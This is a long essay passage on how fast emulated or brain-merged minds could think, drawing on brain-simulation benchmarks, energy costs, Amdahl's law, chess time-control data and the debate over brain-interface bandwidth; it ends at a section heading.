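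Lu's model runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged about 7 spikes a second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30.

The Fudan model is still much faster than its predecessors. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier model with 1.86 billion neurons took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity on Japan's K computer. The Fudan model has 46 times as many neurons and ran up to 38 times faster. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the Fudan model has only about four times as many synapses in total.

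Progress on the benchmark circuit has been uneven. In 2018 the fastest simulation ran at just over half real-time speed. Kurth's team reached nearly twice real-time speed on two ordinary servers, and in 2023 a system called neuroAIx, built from 35 boards of reprogrammable chips, reached 20 times real-time speed. The 2026 record was only 11 per cent faster. Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers would like 100 times real-time speed, partly because learning takes hours or days of brain time and is slow to study at present speeds.

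None of these models is a fast emulation. Of those with a known speed, the models of whole brains or large areas run slower than living tissue, and the ones that run faster are tiny. The benchmark circuit has just under a millionth of a human brain's neurons. None of the models copies an individual's complete wiring. The two human-scale models have fixed synapses, and Lu's also ignores the time spikes take to travel. Adding learning would probably slow these models further, because the computer would have to rewrite synapses as well as read them.

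### How much computing a brain needs

Estimates of the computing needed to run a human brain in real time range from about 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, mostly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Moravec's estimate was lower, at 10¹³, but it was for matching the brain's performance rather than reproducing its neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare how much computation several neuron models need. The leaky integrate-and-fire model takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 86 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a neuron's membrane, can take over a thousand operations per millisecond for each neuron, which raises the total to about 10¹⁷ a second. If each neuron had a thousand compartments of this kind, the total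 would reach about 10²⁰. Modelling the chemistry inside the cells would take far more computation.

Useful detail also has an upper limit, at least for now. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second, and rarely more than a few millionths. Zanichelli's team does not expect anyone to emulate a brain, or even a single neuron, this way in the foreseeable future. Researchers will have to find out by experiment how much detail an emulation needs.

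Until they do, nobody can give a useful estimate of s for a particular computer. The table assumes a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what today's largest machines can do. The power figures assume 60 billion operations per joule. JUPITER exceeds that efficiency, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer*.

| Operations per second of brain time | Highest possible s | Clock time for one subjective hour | Power needed at s = 1 |
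|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 17 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 | 1 hour | 17 megawatts |
| 10²² | 0.0001 | About 14 months | 170 gigawatts |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹² | About 114 million years | 17 billion gigawatts |

At the top of the range, running an emulation in real time would take about a hundred times as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the bottom, a thousandfold speed-up looks possible on existing hardware. Real speeds would be lower, because the table includes only arithmetic and Feng's simulation fell far short of its computer's peak performance.

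### The price of speed

A living brain uses about 20 watts. An emulation that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second at normal speed would use 17 kilowatts on hardware as efficient as JUPITER. It would use 17 megawatts at s = 1,000 and 17 gigawatts, the output of about 17 large nuclear reactors, at s = 1,000,000. A subjective hour would take about 17 kilowatt-hours at any of these speeds, because a faster mind uses more power for less time. That much electricity costs under two dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

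Measurements of real simulations suggest higher energy use. Schöfmann's four chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. At this rate, a brain with 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fired once a second would need 1.3 megawatts, about 80 times the estimate based on arithmetic alone. The electricity for a subjective hour would cost about $130, not counting the computers that control the chips.

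*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) uses two emulated people, Anna and Ben, to explain Hanson's economic argument about speed and computing. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much. She also gets twice as much thinking done, so a subjective hour costs about the same for both.

In tests, chip time and energy use rose faster than speed as the hardware neared its limits. Schöfmann's team found that eight chips did less work than four, and each second of brain time used 2.9 times as much chip time. Kurth's second server made the benchmark circuit about a quarter faster but raised the energy for each synaptic event by 45 per cent. Hanson's rule is therefore a reasonable guide to moderate speeds, but it probably underestimates the cost of the fastest ones.

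His argument also implies a slowest speed worth paying for. Anna and Ben need about the same amount of memory to store their minds, however fast they run. The total cost is roughly:

cost per clock hour = memory cost + (s × computing cost at normal speed)

Suppose memory costs $1 an hour and computing at normal speed costs $1,000 an hour. At s = 1, an upload costs $1,001 an hour. Slowing to s = 0.001 cuts this to $2, which might suit someone who is short of money and has no deadline. Slowing another tenfold saves only 90 cents more an hour, and the upload does a tenth as much thinking. The slowest speed worth using is therefore around s = 0.001, where memory and computing cost the same.

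Hanson used estimates of the brain's memory and computing needs to put the actual limit between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. At that speed, a mind that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about 16 months.

One weakness in this estimate is that the price of memory depends on how quickly a computer has to read it. Each 0.1-millisecond step would last more than 11 days at a ten-billionth of human speed, so cheap disks might be adequate. A fast emulation needs its synapses in expensive memory close to the processors, and even the benchmark circuit needed at least four IPUs to hold it. Slowing a fast upload down for an hour would save little money if its memory stayed reserved. To save more, its owner would have to move the upload to cheaper storage and back.

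### A body and surroundings at the same speed

Besides computing hardware, a lack of sensory input might hold a fast mind back. At s = 1,000, an upload with ordinary eyes and ears would have very little to see or hear. A three-second remark would last 50 subjective minutes, and a camera that took 60 pictures a second would deliver one about every 17 subjective seconds. This might harm the mind as well as bore it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people who argue that emulations need bodies often point to the harm that loss of sensation or movement does to brain function.

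The usual answer is to simulate a body and its surroundings too, and run them at the same speed as the brain. The upload would then see its hand move when it expected to, and a dropped cup would seem to fall at normal speed. Zanichelli and colleagues accept that a virtual body can provide the necessary loop between sensation and movement. Eon's virtual fly already has a simple version of this loop, in which the brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. At s = 1,000, they would have to do so every 15 microseconds.

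Simulating a convincing room would probably take much less computing power than simulating the brain inside it. A current games console draws detailed scenes with about 10¹³ operations a second, 1 per cent of the lowest estimate for the brain. Both requirements would rise with the speed-up factor, s. At s = 1,000, the computer would have to produce 60,000 pictures a second to show the upload 60 in each subjective second. Touch and smell would be harder to simulate, because programmers have had much less practice with them. The body's internal chemistry could be harder still, and researchers disagree about whether an upload would need a copy of its own body or could manage with a standard one.

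Another advantage of simulated surroundings is that the computer can pause them. Rhodes and colleagues distinguish a simulation that keeps up with real time on average from one that finishes every step on time. A robot's brain has to do the second, because a real ball keeps moving while the brain processes a burst of spikes. If the ball is simulated too, the computer can halt it until the brain catches up. The upload would notice nothing, since its own processing would have been held up as well, so engineers would need to worry only about its average speed.

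An upload could also control a physical body, provided the body was small. At the same fingertip speed, an arm a thousandth as long completes its swing in a thousandth of the time. A robot of human proportions would have to be about 1.7 millimetres tall to move as naturally at s = 1,000 as a person does at normal speed.

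## What extra speed alone would achieve

An upload running at s = 1,000 would get a thousand times as much done as a person only if its work consisted entirely of thinking and its thousandth hour of thought was as useful as its first. Most jobs involve waiting for other people, machines or experiments. Tests on chess players and programs suggest that extra thinking time brings shrinking returns.

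### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways a mind might surpass ours. The simplest is speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together, as people do in a company or a field of science. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

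Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes a passage from Bostrom's book about an emulation running at s = 10,000. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A four-hour afternoon would contain 40,000 subjective hours, about twenty years of full-time work, so the thesis is plausible if it requires only reading and writing. Like Moravec, Bostrom imagines a dropped object. The emulation has time to order a replacement for a friend's teacup while the cup is still falling, but next-day delivery would take more than 27 subjective years.

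Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could do by first creating other kinds of mind. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. But a fast mind that builds a better one is no longer relying on speed alone, so direct reach is the fairer measure of what speed achieves.

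*Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, as the engineer at s = 1,000 matched or beat her thousand copies. Groups also lose time communicating. Their main advantage is variety. A single fast mind could in principle try several approaches in turn, but an engineer might find it hard to think like a chemist however much time she had.

The number of scientists has grown greatly, but how much this has helped science is disputed. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists rose. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can read only a fraction of what their colleagues write. A single fast mind would avoid much of that problem. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene,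 thought researchers had already made the easy discoveries. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires, but a publishable one a few years later needed several layers in exact alignment. A fast mind would also run out of easy discoveries, and would do so sooner. The estimated decline is weak evidence for either explanation, because the estimate was informal and lists of famous advances may leave out much of modern science.

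### Whether speed can stand in for quality

Vinge doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At s = 1,000,000, a dog's mind would live through those years in under nine hours. In an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he applied the same reasoning to people. He wrote that uploads with a higher clock rate would seem superhuman to outsiders but "would not become much greater within themselves".

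The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks no mind could be qualitatively better than ours. He argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* that the brain is a general-purpose computer, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory, and technology can extend both. He also believes our software makes us universal explainers, able to understand any explanation that any other being could.

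*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something else, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world has no explanation, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

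Deutsch would expect no more from the fast dog than Vinge does. He thinks animals run sophisticated programs supplied by their genes but cannot create explanations. A wolf, for example, can chase a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest but cannot tell a story about the chase. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind's program if someone changed the brain neuron by neuron, though he calls the idea highly immoral. On this view, extra speed would not give the dog human insight, because its brain would still be running a program that cannot create explanations.

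Vinge and Deutsch therefore agree about dogs but disagree about whether minds could surpass ours in kind. Vinge assumes they could, in the way that ours surpass a dog's. Deutsch assumes that there is a single threshold, which humans have already crossed, and that beyond it minds can gain only speed and memory.

His reply to Rees is too quick, because a fact could have an ordinary explanation that is too long or too tangled for a human to hold in mind. Commenters on the same page also object that calculating is different from understanding. Given unlimited paper and time, one of them could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still have nothing to say about the result. Another accepts that he might come to understand anything if new hardware gradually became part of his brain, but that would change more than his speed.

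Even if Deutsch is right that speed and memory are what matter, an upload that is only faster still has the working memory of an ordinary person and must rely on notes for the rest. Some problems would also remain out of reach. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and has versions that nobody could solve in the age of the universe. If each further step in a search doubles the number of possibilities, s = 1,000 allows only about ten more steps in the same clock time, and s = 1,000,000 only about twenty.

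### Thinking time in chess

Researchers can measure the value of extra thinking time in chess, because games are timed and strong programs can grade every move. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

Extra thinking time seems to help chess players less when they already have plenty. Ken Regan, who rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results, compared fast and slow events in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018). With 25 minutes each plus ten seconds a move, about a quarter of the standard time, elite players performed 200 to 210 rating points below their usual level. In World Rapid Championship games, which allow ten minutes less, they performed 280 to 290 points below it. Over a 60-move game, those ten minutes are nearly 30 per cent of a player's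 time, and losing them lowered performance by about 80 points. The chess master Greg Shahade estimated that cutting the standard time by a similar percentage would lower performance by only about 30 points, which Regan thought about right.

Regan called these figures preliminary, and individual players vary. Magnus Carlsen won the 2018 world championship in fast tie-break games, and Regan rated his play in them at 2945, higher than in the slow games of the same match. But the margin of error was 190 points, and Regan accepted that an opponent's collapse can inflate such a rating.

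*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that, for most chess players, a small increase in the share of possible moves that were blunders affected error rates more than a large increase in available time. Extra time helped stronger players more, so the benefit of speeding up an uploaded mind may depend on how skilled the original person was.

Severe time pressure harms chess play. In the most rushed positions studied in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a model that imitated human players without taking the clock into account outplayed them by about 0.15 pawns per move. According to Lichess, a 2025 study of 12.5 million online games by Russek and colleagues concluded that people think longer when further thought is more valuable. If so, extra time would help players less than the time they already have.

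Testers can run cleaner experiments with chess programs. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller matched the program Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time. Both sides also received a little extra time for each move. He ran 3,000 games at each of eight successive doublings, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*. The table shows four of these doublings.

| Starting time for each side | Gain from doubling | Wins for the slower-paced side | Draws | Losses |
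|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds against 10 | 144 Elo | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 80 seconds against 40 | 112 Elo | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 320 seconds against 160 | 93 Elo | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 2,560 seconds against 1,280 | 51 Elo | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Eight doublings of thinking time, a 256-fold increase, added a total of 766 points. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from the first four doublings.

Part of this decline is an artefact of the Elo scale. Strong players draw more often, and draws pull the two sides' scores together. Chess programmers point out in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the returns shrink much less if draws are left out. In Strangmüller's figures, the side with more time won 7.7 games for each loss at the first doubling and 4.3 at the last. Converted to Elo, those ratios fall from 355 points to 254, a drop of 28 per cent, compared with 65 per cent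 when draws count.

The returns also depend on the program. In a self-published test, Alsakka (2026) let a small program examine more possible continuations without changing how it judged positions. Beyond 800 continuations, it gained about 55 points with each doubling. The gains had not levelled off at 12,800, where the program was 519 points stronger than with no search. Speed substituted for better judgement in that test. Blass claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling that once brought about 70 points. Programs that strong may have little room left to improve. Mathematics and engineering have no equivalent of a perfect game, so the returns there might last longer, but they are much harder to measure.

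### Amdahl's law

A chess player at the board does little except think. Most other work includes steps that faster thought cannot shorten, and a formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much they matter. Suppose a task originally takes one unit of time, and a share p of it is pure thought. A speed-up factor of s shortens the thinking to p/s, while the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The overall gain, S, is the old time divided by the new:

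S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-day job takes nine days of thinking and one day of waiting, p is 0.9. At s = 1,000, the thinking takes 13 minutes but the waiting still takes a day, so the whole job is done only about ten times faster.

| Share of pure thought, p | S at s = 10 | S at s = 1,000 | S at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
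| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If a fraction p of a task is thought, speeding up thought alone can never make the whole task more than 1/(1 − p) times faster. For a task that is nine-tenths thought, the limit is tenfold, so thinking 1,000,000 times faster instead of 1,000 times faster makes almost no difference.

For an upload, pure thought includes anything that happens inside the computer at the upload's own speed. Licklider's hours of plotting graphs would count, because an upload could draw them at a simulated desk, but waiting for a colleague to answer a letter would not.

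### A mathematician, a programmer and a drug developer

The times in these examples are invented, and real projects vary widely. Suppose a mathematician needs a year to prove a theorem and spends one week of it waiting for replies from colleagues. At s = 1,000, she would finish in a little over a week, about 50 times faster. If a journal then took six months to review the proof, the whole process from first idea to publication would be just under three times faster.

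Suppose a programmer spends six hours of an eight-hour day thinking and writing code, and two hours waiting for tests to run or for customers to respond. His p is 0.75, and his gain at s = 1,000 is about four. A five-minute test would feel to him like about three and a half days, because the computer running it would be no faster than before.

A drug developer would gain the least. If a new drug takes ten years, and nine of them go on laboratory work and patient trials, p is only 0.1. The extra speed would cut the remaining year of thought to about nine hours, so the drug would still take just over nine years.

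Much of the disagreement about fast minds is about the value of p for civilisation as a whole. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is fairly low. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expects faster thought to do little for progress because slower processes would soon hold progress up. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view and calls human brain power "arguably" the main limit on the rate at which civilisation develops.

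In a discussion with Hal Finney and colleagues, Hanson argued that progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. He added that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice. Finney replied that the total power of computers was still too small to make much difference.

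Amdahl's law is another reply to the point about processors. Twentieth-century computers mainly sped up arithmetic and record-keeping, which were a small share of most work, so even a millionfold improvement could not have made the work as a whole much faster. An upload would speed up the rest of thinking too. But Hanson's point about unused ideas would still apply, because putting an idea into practice usually takes more than thought.

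### A room where time runs faster

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* to examine the value of speed. The door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so the speedup s is 365. Until the door opens, nobody can leave, bring in supplies or send a message.

Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for a room where time passes faster than it does outside. A student could come out within weeks with a dozen PhDs, but she would have lived through all the years of study. She would be about 40 and would have spent her best years in a kind of prison. A scientist would have to bring every book, chemical and spare part she might need, and she might have to wait a year for an answer that one email could have got her. Without outside critics, she could waste months on a small mistake, and members of a group might persuade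 one another that the mistake was correct.

People racing against competitors would benefit most from extra speed. A hedge fund or software company might pay millions to have a year's research done by tomorrow. But if Google sped up its Android programmers, others would still have to test and review the year's worth of code they produced and deliver it to customers.

Some of the room's better uses have little to do with thought. Wine and cheese would mature in a day, and biologists could complete a year-long study of ageing in monkeys just as quickly. A fast upload could not speed up either process, because cheese and monkeys outside the computer would still age at their usual pace.

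Gwern thinks an upload would be better off than a person in the room in most other ways. It could send messages whenever it liked. A web page that took one second to load would keep it waiting six subjective minutes at s = 365, which is annoying but much better than waiting for the door. It could use the outside world's power stations and factories, and its body would not age while it studied. If it ran out of useful things to do, it could switch to another task or slow to normal speed. Gwern also expects uploads to be able to change themselves in ways people can't, though that advantage would come from redesign rather than speed.

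Gwern suspects that sceptics about fast thought are picturing someone trapped in a room, cut off from the outside world. Communication would solve the worst problems of that isolation, but it wouldn't shorten steps that take time in the outside world. A three-year drug trial would still take three years, even if an uploaded mind could email the doctors. To benefit fully from its speed, the upload would need something else to do while it waited.

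### Choosing different work

Amdahl's law limits how soon any one job can finish, but it doesn't limit how many can be under way, so an upload could avoid much of the waiting by running many projects at once. The ten-day job discussed earlier needs nine days of thinking and one day of work by other people. At s = 1,000, the upload would finish its thinking in 13 minutes and could then start another job. By the time other people had finished their work on the first job, it would have completed the thinking for about 110 more. Each job would still take just over a day, but the upload would get through a thousand times as many as a person who also filled the waits with other work.

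An upload could stay busy by switching to other jobs while it waited for outside results, but only if there were more than a hundred worthwhile jobs and enough people or machines to do the outside part of each. It might also forget why it wanted a result before the result arrived, because a one-day wait would last 2.7 subjective years at a 1,000-fold speedup.

A faster mind could choose work that is nearly all thought, such as mathematics or software design. But the value of that work would probably fall as the supply grew. Proving a thousand times as many theorems, for example, would not increase the number of medicines by the same factor.

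Extra thought can also make slow experiments more productive. If one in ten of a drug company's candidates succeeds, and better planning raises this to two in ten, the company gets twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Each trial still takes as long, so measuring only the length of each project would miss the improvement.

Simulation could increase the gain further by replacing some of the experiments. Finney argued that computers would run larger and more realistic simulations than people could run in their heads, and gave the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that could examine billions of positions. If reliable simulations replaced half the drug developer's nine years of outside work, her gain would double from 1.1 to 2.2.

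But running the developer's mind faster would not speed up her simulations. At s = 1,000, she would wait more than a year of subjective time for a ten-hour calculation, and some calculations, such as simulating how a protein folds, have to proceed step by step. She would also need experiments to find out whether the simulation was right, because nobody knows all the rules that govern a human liver the way programmers know the rules of chess, which they can simulate perfectly.

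### Wear on a fast mind

All these estimates assume that the upload stays fit for work. Vinge doubted this and guessed that a human-like mind at a million times our speed would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed is about 57,000 subjective years, so his guess is generous about the mind's endurance. He later suggests in the same essay that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which would take little more than a day at s = 1,000,000. At s = 1,000, a few thousand subjective years would take several years of outside time, and three weeks would amount to 57 subjective years, the length of a long career. There is little evidence for either guess, since nobody has lived much beyond 120.

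Vinge's worry also qualifies Gwern's claim that an upload would not age. An upload would have no ageing tissue, but it would still accumulate experiences. In living people, habits build up while cells age, so it is hard to know how much mental decline the habits alone would cause.

Isolation might cause trouble sooner. At s = 1,000, an upload would experience an hour's wait for a friend's reply as nearly six weeks. People accept isolated work on oil rigs and at Antarctic stations, as Gwern notes, but they usually go home within weeks or months. Other uploads running at the same speed could provide company, although a small closed group might reinforce its members' mistakes.

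Unused skills would also fade. An upload that worked on one problem for a clock year at s = 1,000 would live through a thousand subjective years, and by the end it might have forgotten how to hold an ordinary conversation. Moravec's proposal to delay the onset of boredom could remove a useful signal, because boredom often prompts people to abandon work that isn't making progress.

Rest would be a simpler remedy and would take little clock time. At s = 1,000, a night's sleep takes 29 seconds and a fortnight's holiday takes 20 minutes. Rest might relieve tiredness, but it would not undo centuries of habit.

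A more drastic remedy is to go back to an earlier copy. The upload's owner could save it when it was rested and fully trained, run it for a subjective month, keep its results and then start again from the saved state. Each run would take 43 minutes at s = 1,000, and no copy would be more than a month older than the original. But each new copy would know about the earlier runs only from their notes. If every run left a day's reading, the thirty-first copy would start less than a day after the first in real time and spend its whole subjective month catching up.

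The owner could avoid some of that reading by saving a new copy whenever the upload finished an important stage of the work. Later runs would then begin with everything it had learned, but also with any wear it had suffered. If learning and wear turned out to be changes in the same synapses, nobody could erase the wear and keep the learning.

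## What merging with computers could add

Nobody can speed up living neurons or restore them from a saved copy, so what merging adds depends on which parts of a person's thinking the computer takes over.

### Four degrees of merging

In its loosest form, merging means using machines as tools. An engineer who uses a laptop for arithmetic, searching and drawing finishes those parts of her work sooner, as Licklider hoped, but she doesn't reason any faster.

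A direct brain-computer interface would replace a user's keyboard and perhaps her screen. Electrodes would pick up what she wanted to ask, and in more ambitious versions the answer would arrive as signals in her brain. She would exchange information with the computer faster, but she would still have to think of the question and understand the answer.

In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from brain tissue one region at a time, as in Moravec's thought experiment. An artificial region could run fast on anything it could finish without input from the rest of the brain. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose a gentler version that adds to the brain before taking anything away. Their "exocortex" is a prosthetic extension that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. As the brain aged, more and more of the person's memories and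 habits would move to it.

The same paper is mainly about joining several minds through artificial connections between their brains. A weak connection would only improve communication, but a strong one might merge the minds into one, which Sotala and Valpola compare to a split-brain operation in reverse. In that operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain. A weak connection would let people explain things faster but not reason faster. For example, an engineer could pass a half-formed design to a colleague without drawing it. A full merger could even slow them down, because two people can follow two trains of thought at once, while a single mind may manage only one.

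The two halves of a brain also develop together and spend years learning to interpret each other's signals, while two adults' brains would have to start from nothing. Hardware that could match the connection between the halves is also a long way off. Neuralink, the best-known maker of brain implants, uses 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 fibres in that connection.

### The slowest necessary part

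Amdahl's law applies to a merged mind too. If living tissue must do a fifth of the work while everything else waits, the merged mind can think at most five times faster, however fast the machine is.

Replacing four-fifths of a brain would not necessarily achieve even the fivefold gain, because the remaining fifth could account for more than a fifth of the time a thought takes. Brain regions constantly send signals back and forth. If a decision took 50 exchanges with one remaining living region, and each exchange took 10 milliseconds, the decision would take half a second even if every other region were instantaneous. The artificial regions might also have to delay their signals. Whether a living synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on which of two neurons fires first, and by how many milliseconds, so signals that arrived too early could disrupt learning.

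Gradual replacement would therefore bring most of its gain in speed near the end. Someone with a mostly artificial brain might still think only a few times faster than people with ordinary brains. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) similarly argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, whether by gradual replacement or by scanning.

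### The bandwidth argument

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, thinks a direct interface could achieve much more than this. His case has four premises:

- People think much faster than they can speak or type.
- Slow output is the main obstacle to working with a computer at anything like the computer's pace.
- An implant that records from enough neurons could carry thoughts out directly at a far higher rate.
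- The computer could make good use of the extra information, so the person and the computer would think faster together.

According to Dezeen, Elon Musk estimated that computers communicate at a trillion bits a second and that people speak or type at ten. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits can identify one of 1,024 possibilities. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, Musk said that implants might reach a million bits a second in about five years. He argued that without them, an AI would get bored waiting for people to finish a few words, as if it were "talking to a tree".

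Musk also told Fridman that people average less than one bit a second over a whole day. That may well be true, but people spend most of the day asleep, silent or listening, so the average doesn't show how much they could say.

In explaining why speech is slow, Musk also said that much of the brain's work in conversation is compressing a complicated idea into a few syllables, which the listener has to expand again. An interface that read the idea before compression might save both people some effort. But Musk conceded that compression is useful because it forces a speaker to pick out what matters most, and he expected faster communication to become "far more verbose". If so, some of the additional data sent would not convey any more thought.

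### Ten bits a second

The easiest premise to test is that people think much faster than they can speak. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of human performance from almost a century of experiments, games and contests. For each task, they asked how many different outcomes a person could bring about in a given time, ignoring variations that made no difference to the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

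An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A speaker at the pace recommended for narration, 160 words a minute, produces about 13.

Those figures could reflect slow fingers and tongues, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record-holder took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second. If slow hands were the main obstacle, he should have spent much less time looking than turning. Memory champions take in information at similar rates. One memorised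 the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits a second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5.

The senses gather about a hundred million times as much information as a person uses, and Zheng and Meister say nobody has explained why. A single light-detecting cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries up to 100 million bits a second.

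Zheng and Meister suggest that the difference arises because the eye and the early visual areas process thousands of patches of an image side by side, while people seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although weighing them all at once would be an enormous advantage. People could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they feel as though they were having them all, which Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". They predict that Elon Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well.

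Zheng and Meister's figure of ten bits per second is the same as the one Dezeen attributes to Musk, but they disagree with him about whether thought itself runs faster than that. By their rough calculation, a person who took in information at the rate of a champion card memoriser, day and night for a hundred years, would absorb about 30 billion bits. Musk's link, at a million bits per second, could carry that in a little over eight hours, and it is hard to see what more a user would have to send.

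Bostrom made much the same objection to interfaces in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the eyes already supply the brain with data very quickly, and that the slow step is making sense of it. The same objection applies to output if thoughts take longer to form than to send. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a Substack post by mdserruya, compares people with bonobos, whose eyes and other channels to the outside world have about the same capacity as ours. Greater capacity therefore can't be what makes people better at mathematics.

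The brain's pace may be hard to change for evolutionary reasons. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that mammals' brains differ several-thousandfold in size but share many rhythms at similar frequencies. One proposed reason is that muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so the brain's commands have to reach muscles within similar periods. If the brain's rhythms evolved to suit muscles, bypassing the muscles would not speed those rhythms up. This evolutionary explanation is suggestive, but it does not measure how fast people can think.

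### Replies to the estimate

Ten bits a second is only a rough figure, because it depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives two estimates for speech, about 39 bits a second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Reading is thus about three or four times as fast as expert typing, which gives some support to Musk's complaint about output, but the gap is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

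The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals the brain uses to control standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in Nature Neuroscience titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

Paradromics, a company that makes high-capacity brain implants, puts a number on this kind of objection. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, and records them ten times a second:

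14 joint groups × log₂(10) bits × 10 times a second = about 465 bits a second

This calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment. But an arm that was moving left a tenth of a second ago is probably still moving left, and a bent knee makes some ankle positions much more likely than others. The true figure must therefore be lower, just as the predictability of English reduces the information in each character from nearly five bits to about one. Paradromics also has an interest in showing that implants need a lot of data.

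Paradromics is more convincing when it says that people want more from an implant than a completed task. A paralysed golfer could tell a robot to hit the ball, but that would not be the same as playing golf. Natural movement may well require hundreds of bits a second, and regaining it would be valuable to her, but it would not help her think faster. The company itself acknowledges elsewhere that the 10-bit finding seems to overturn stories of transcendence that assume input and output hold people back.

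Every measurement so far relies on behaviour, and this objection is harder to rule out. Jiang accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist, and that its size remains an empirical question. The speedcubers and memory champions are evidence against a much faster stream, because they had a strong incentive to use one, but they could only report what they could remember. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that there may be a speed limit that neural engineering cannot bypass, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

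A smaller gain is still likely for many people. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study described in The New York Times typed an average of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second. An interface that let an average typist communicate at 13 bits a second would triple her output, though she could also get that improvement by dictating.

### Reading signals out of the brain

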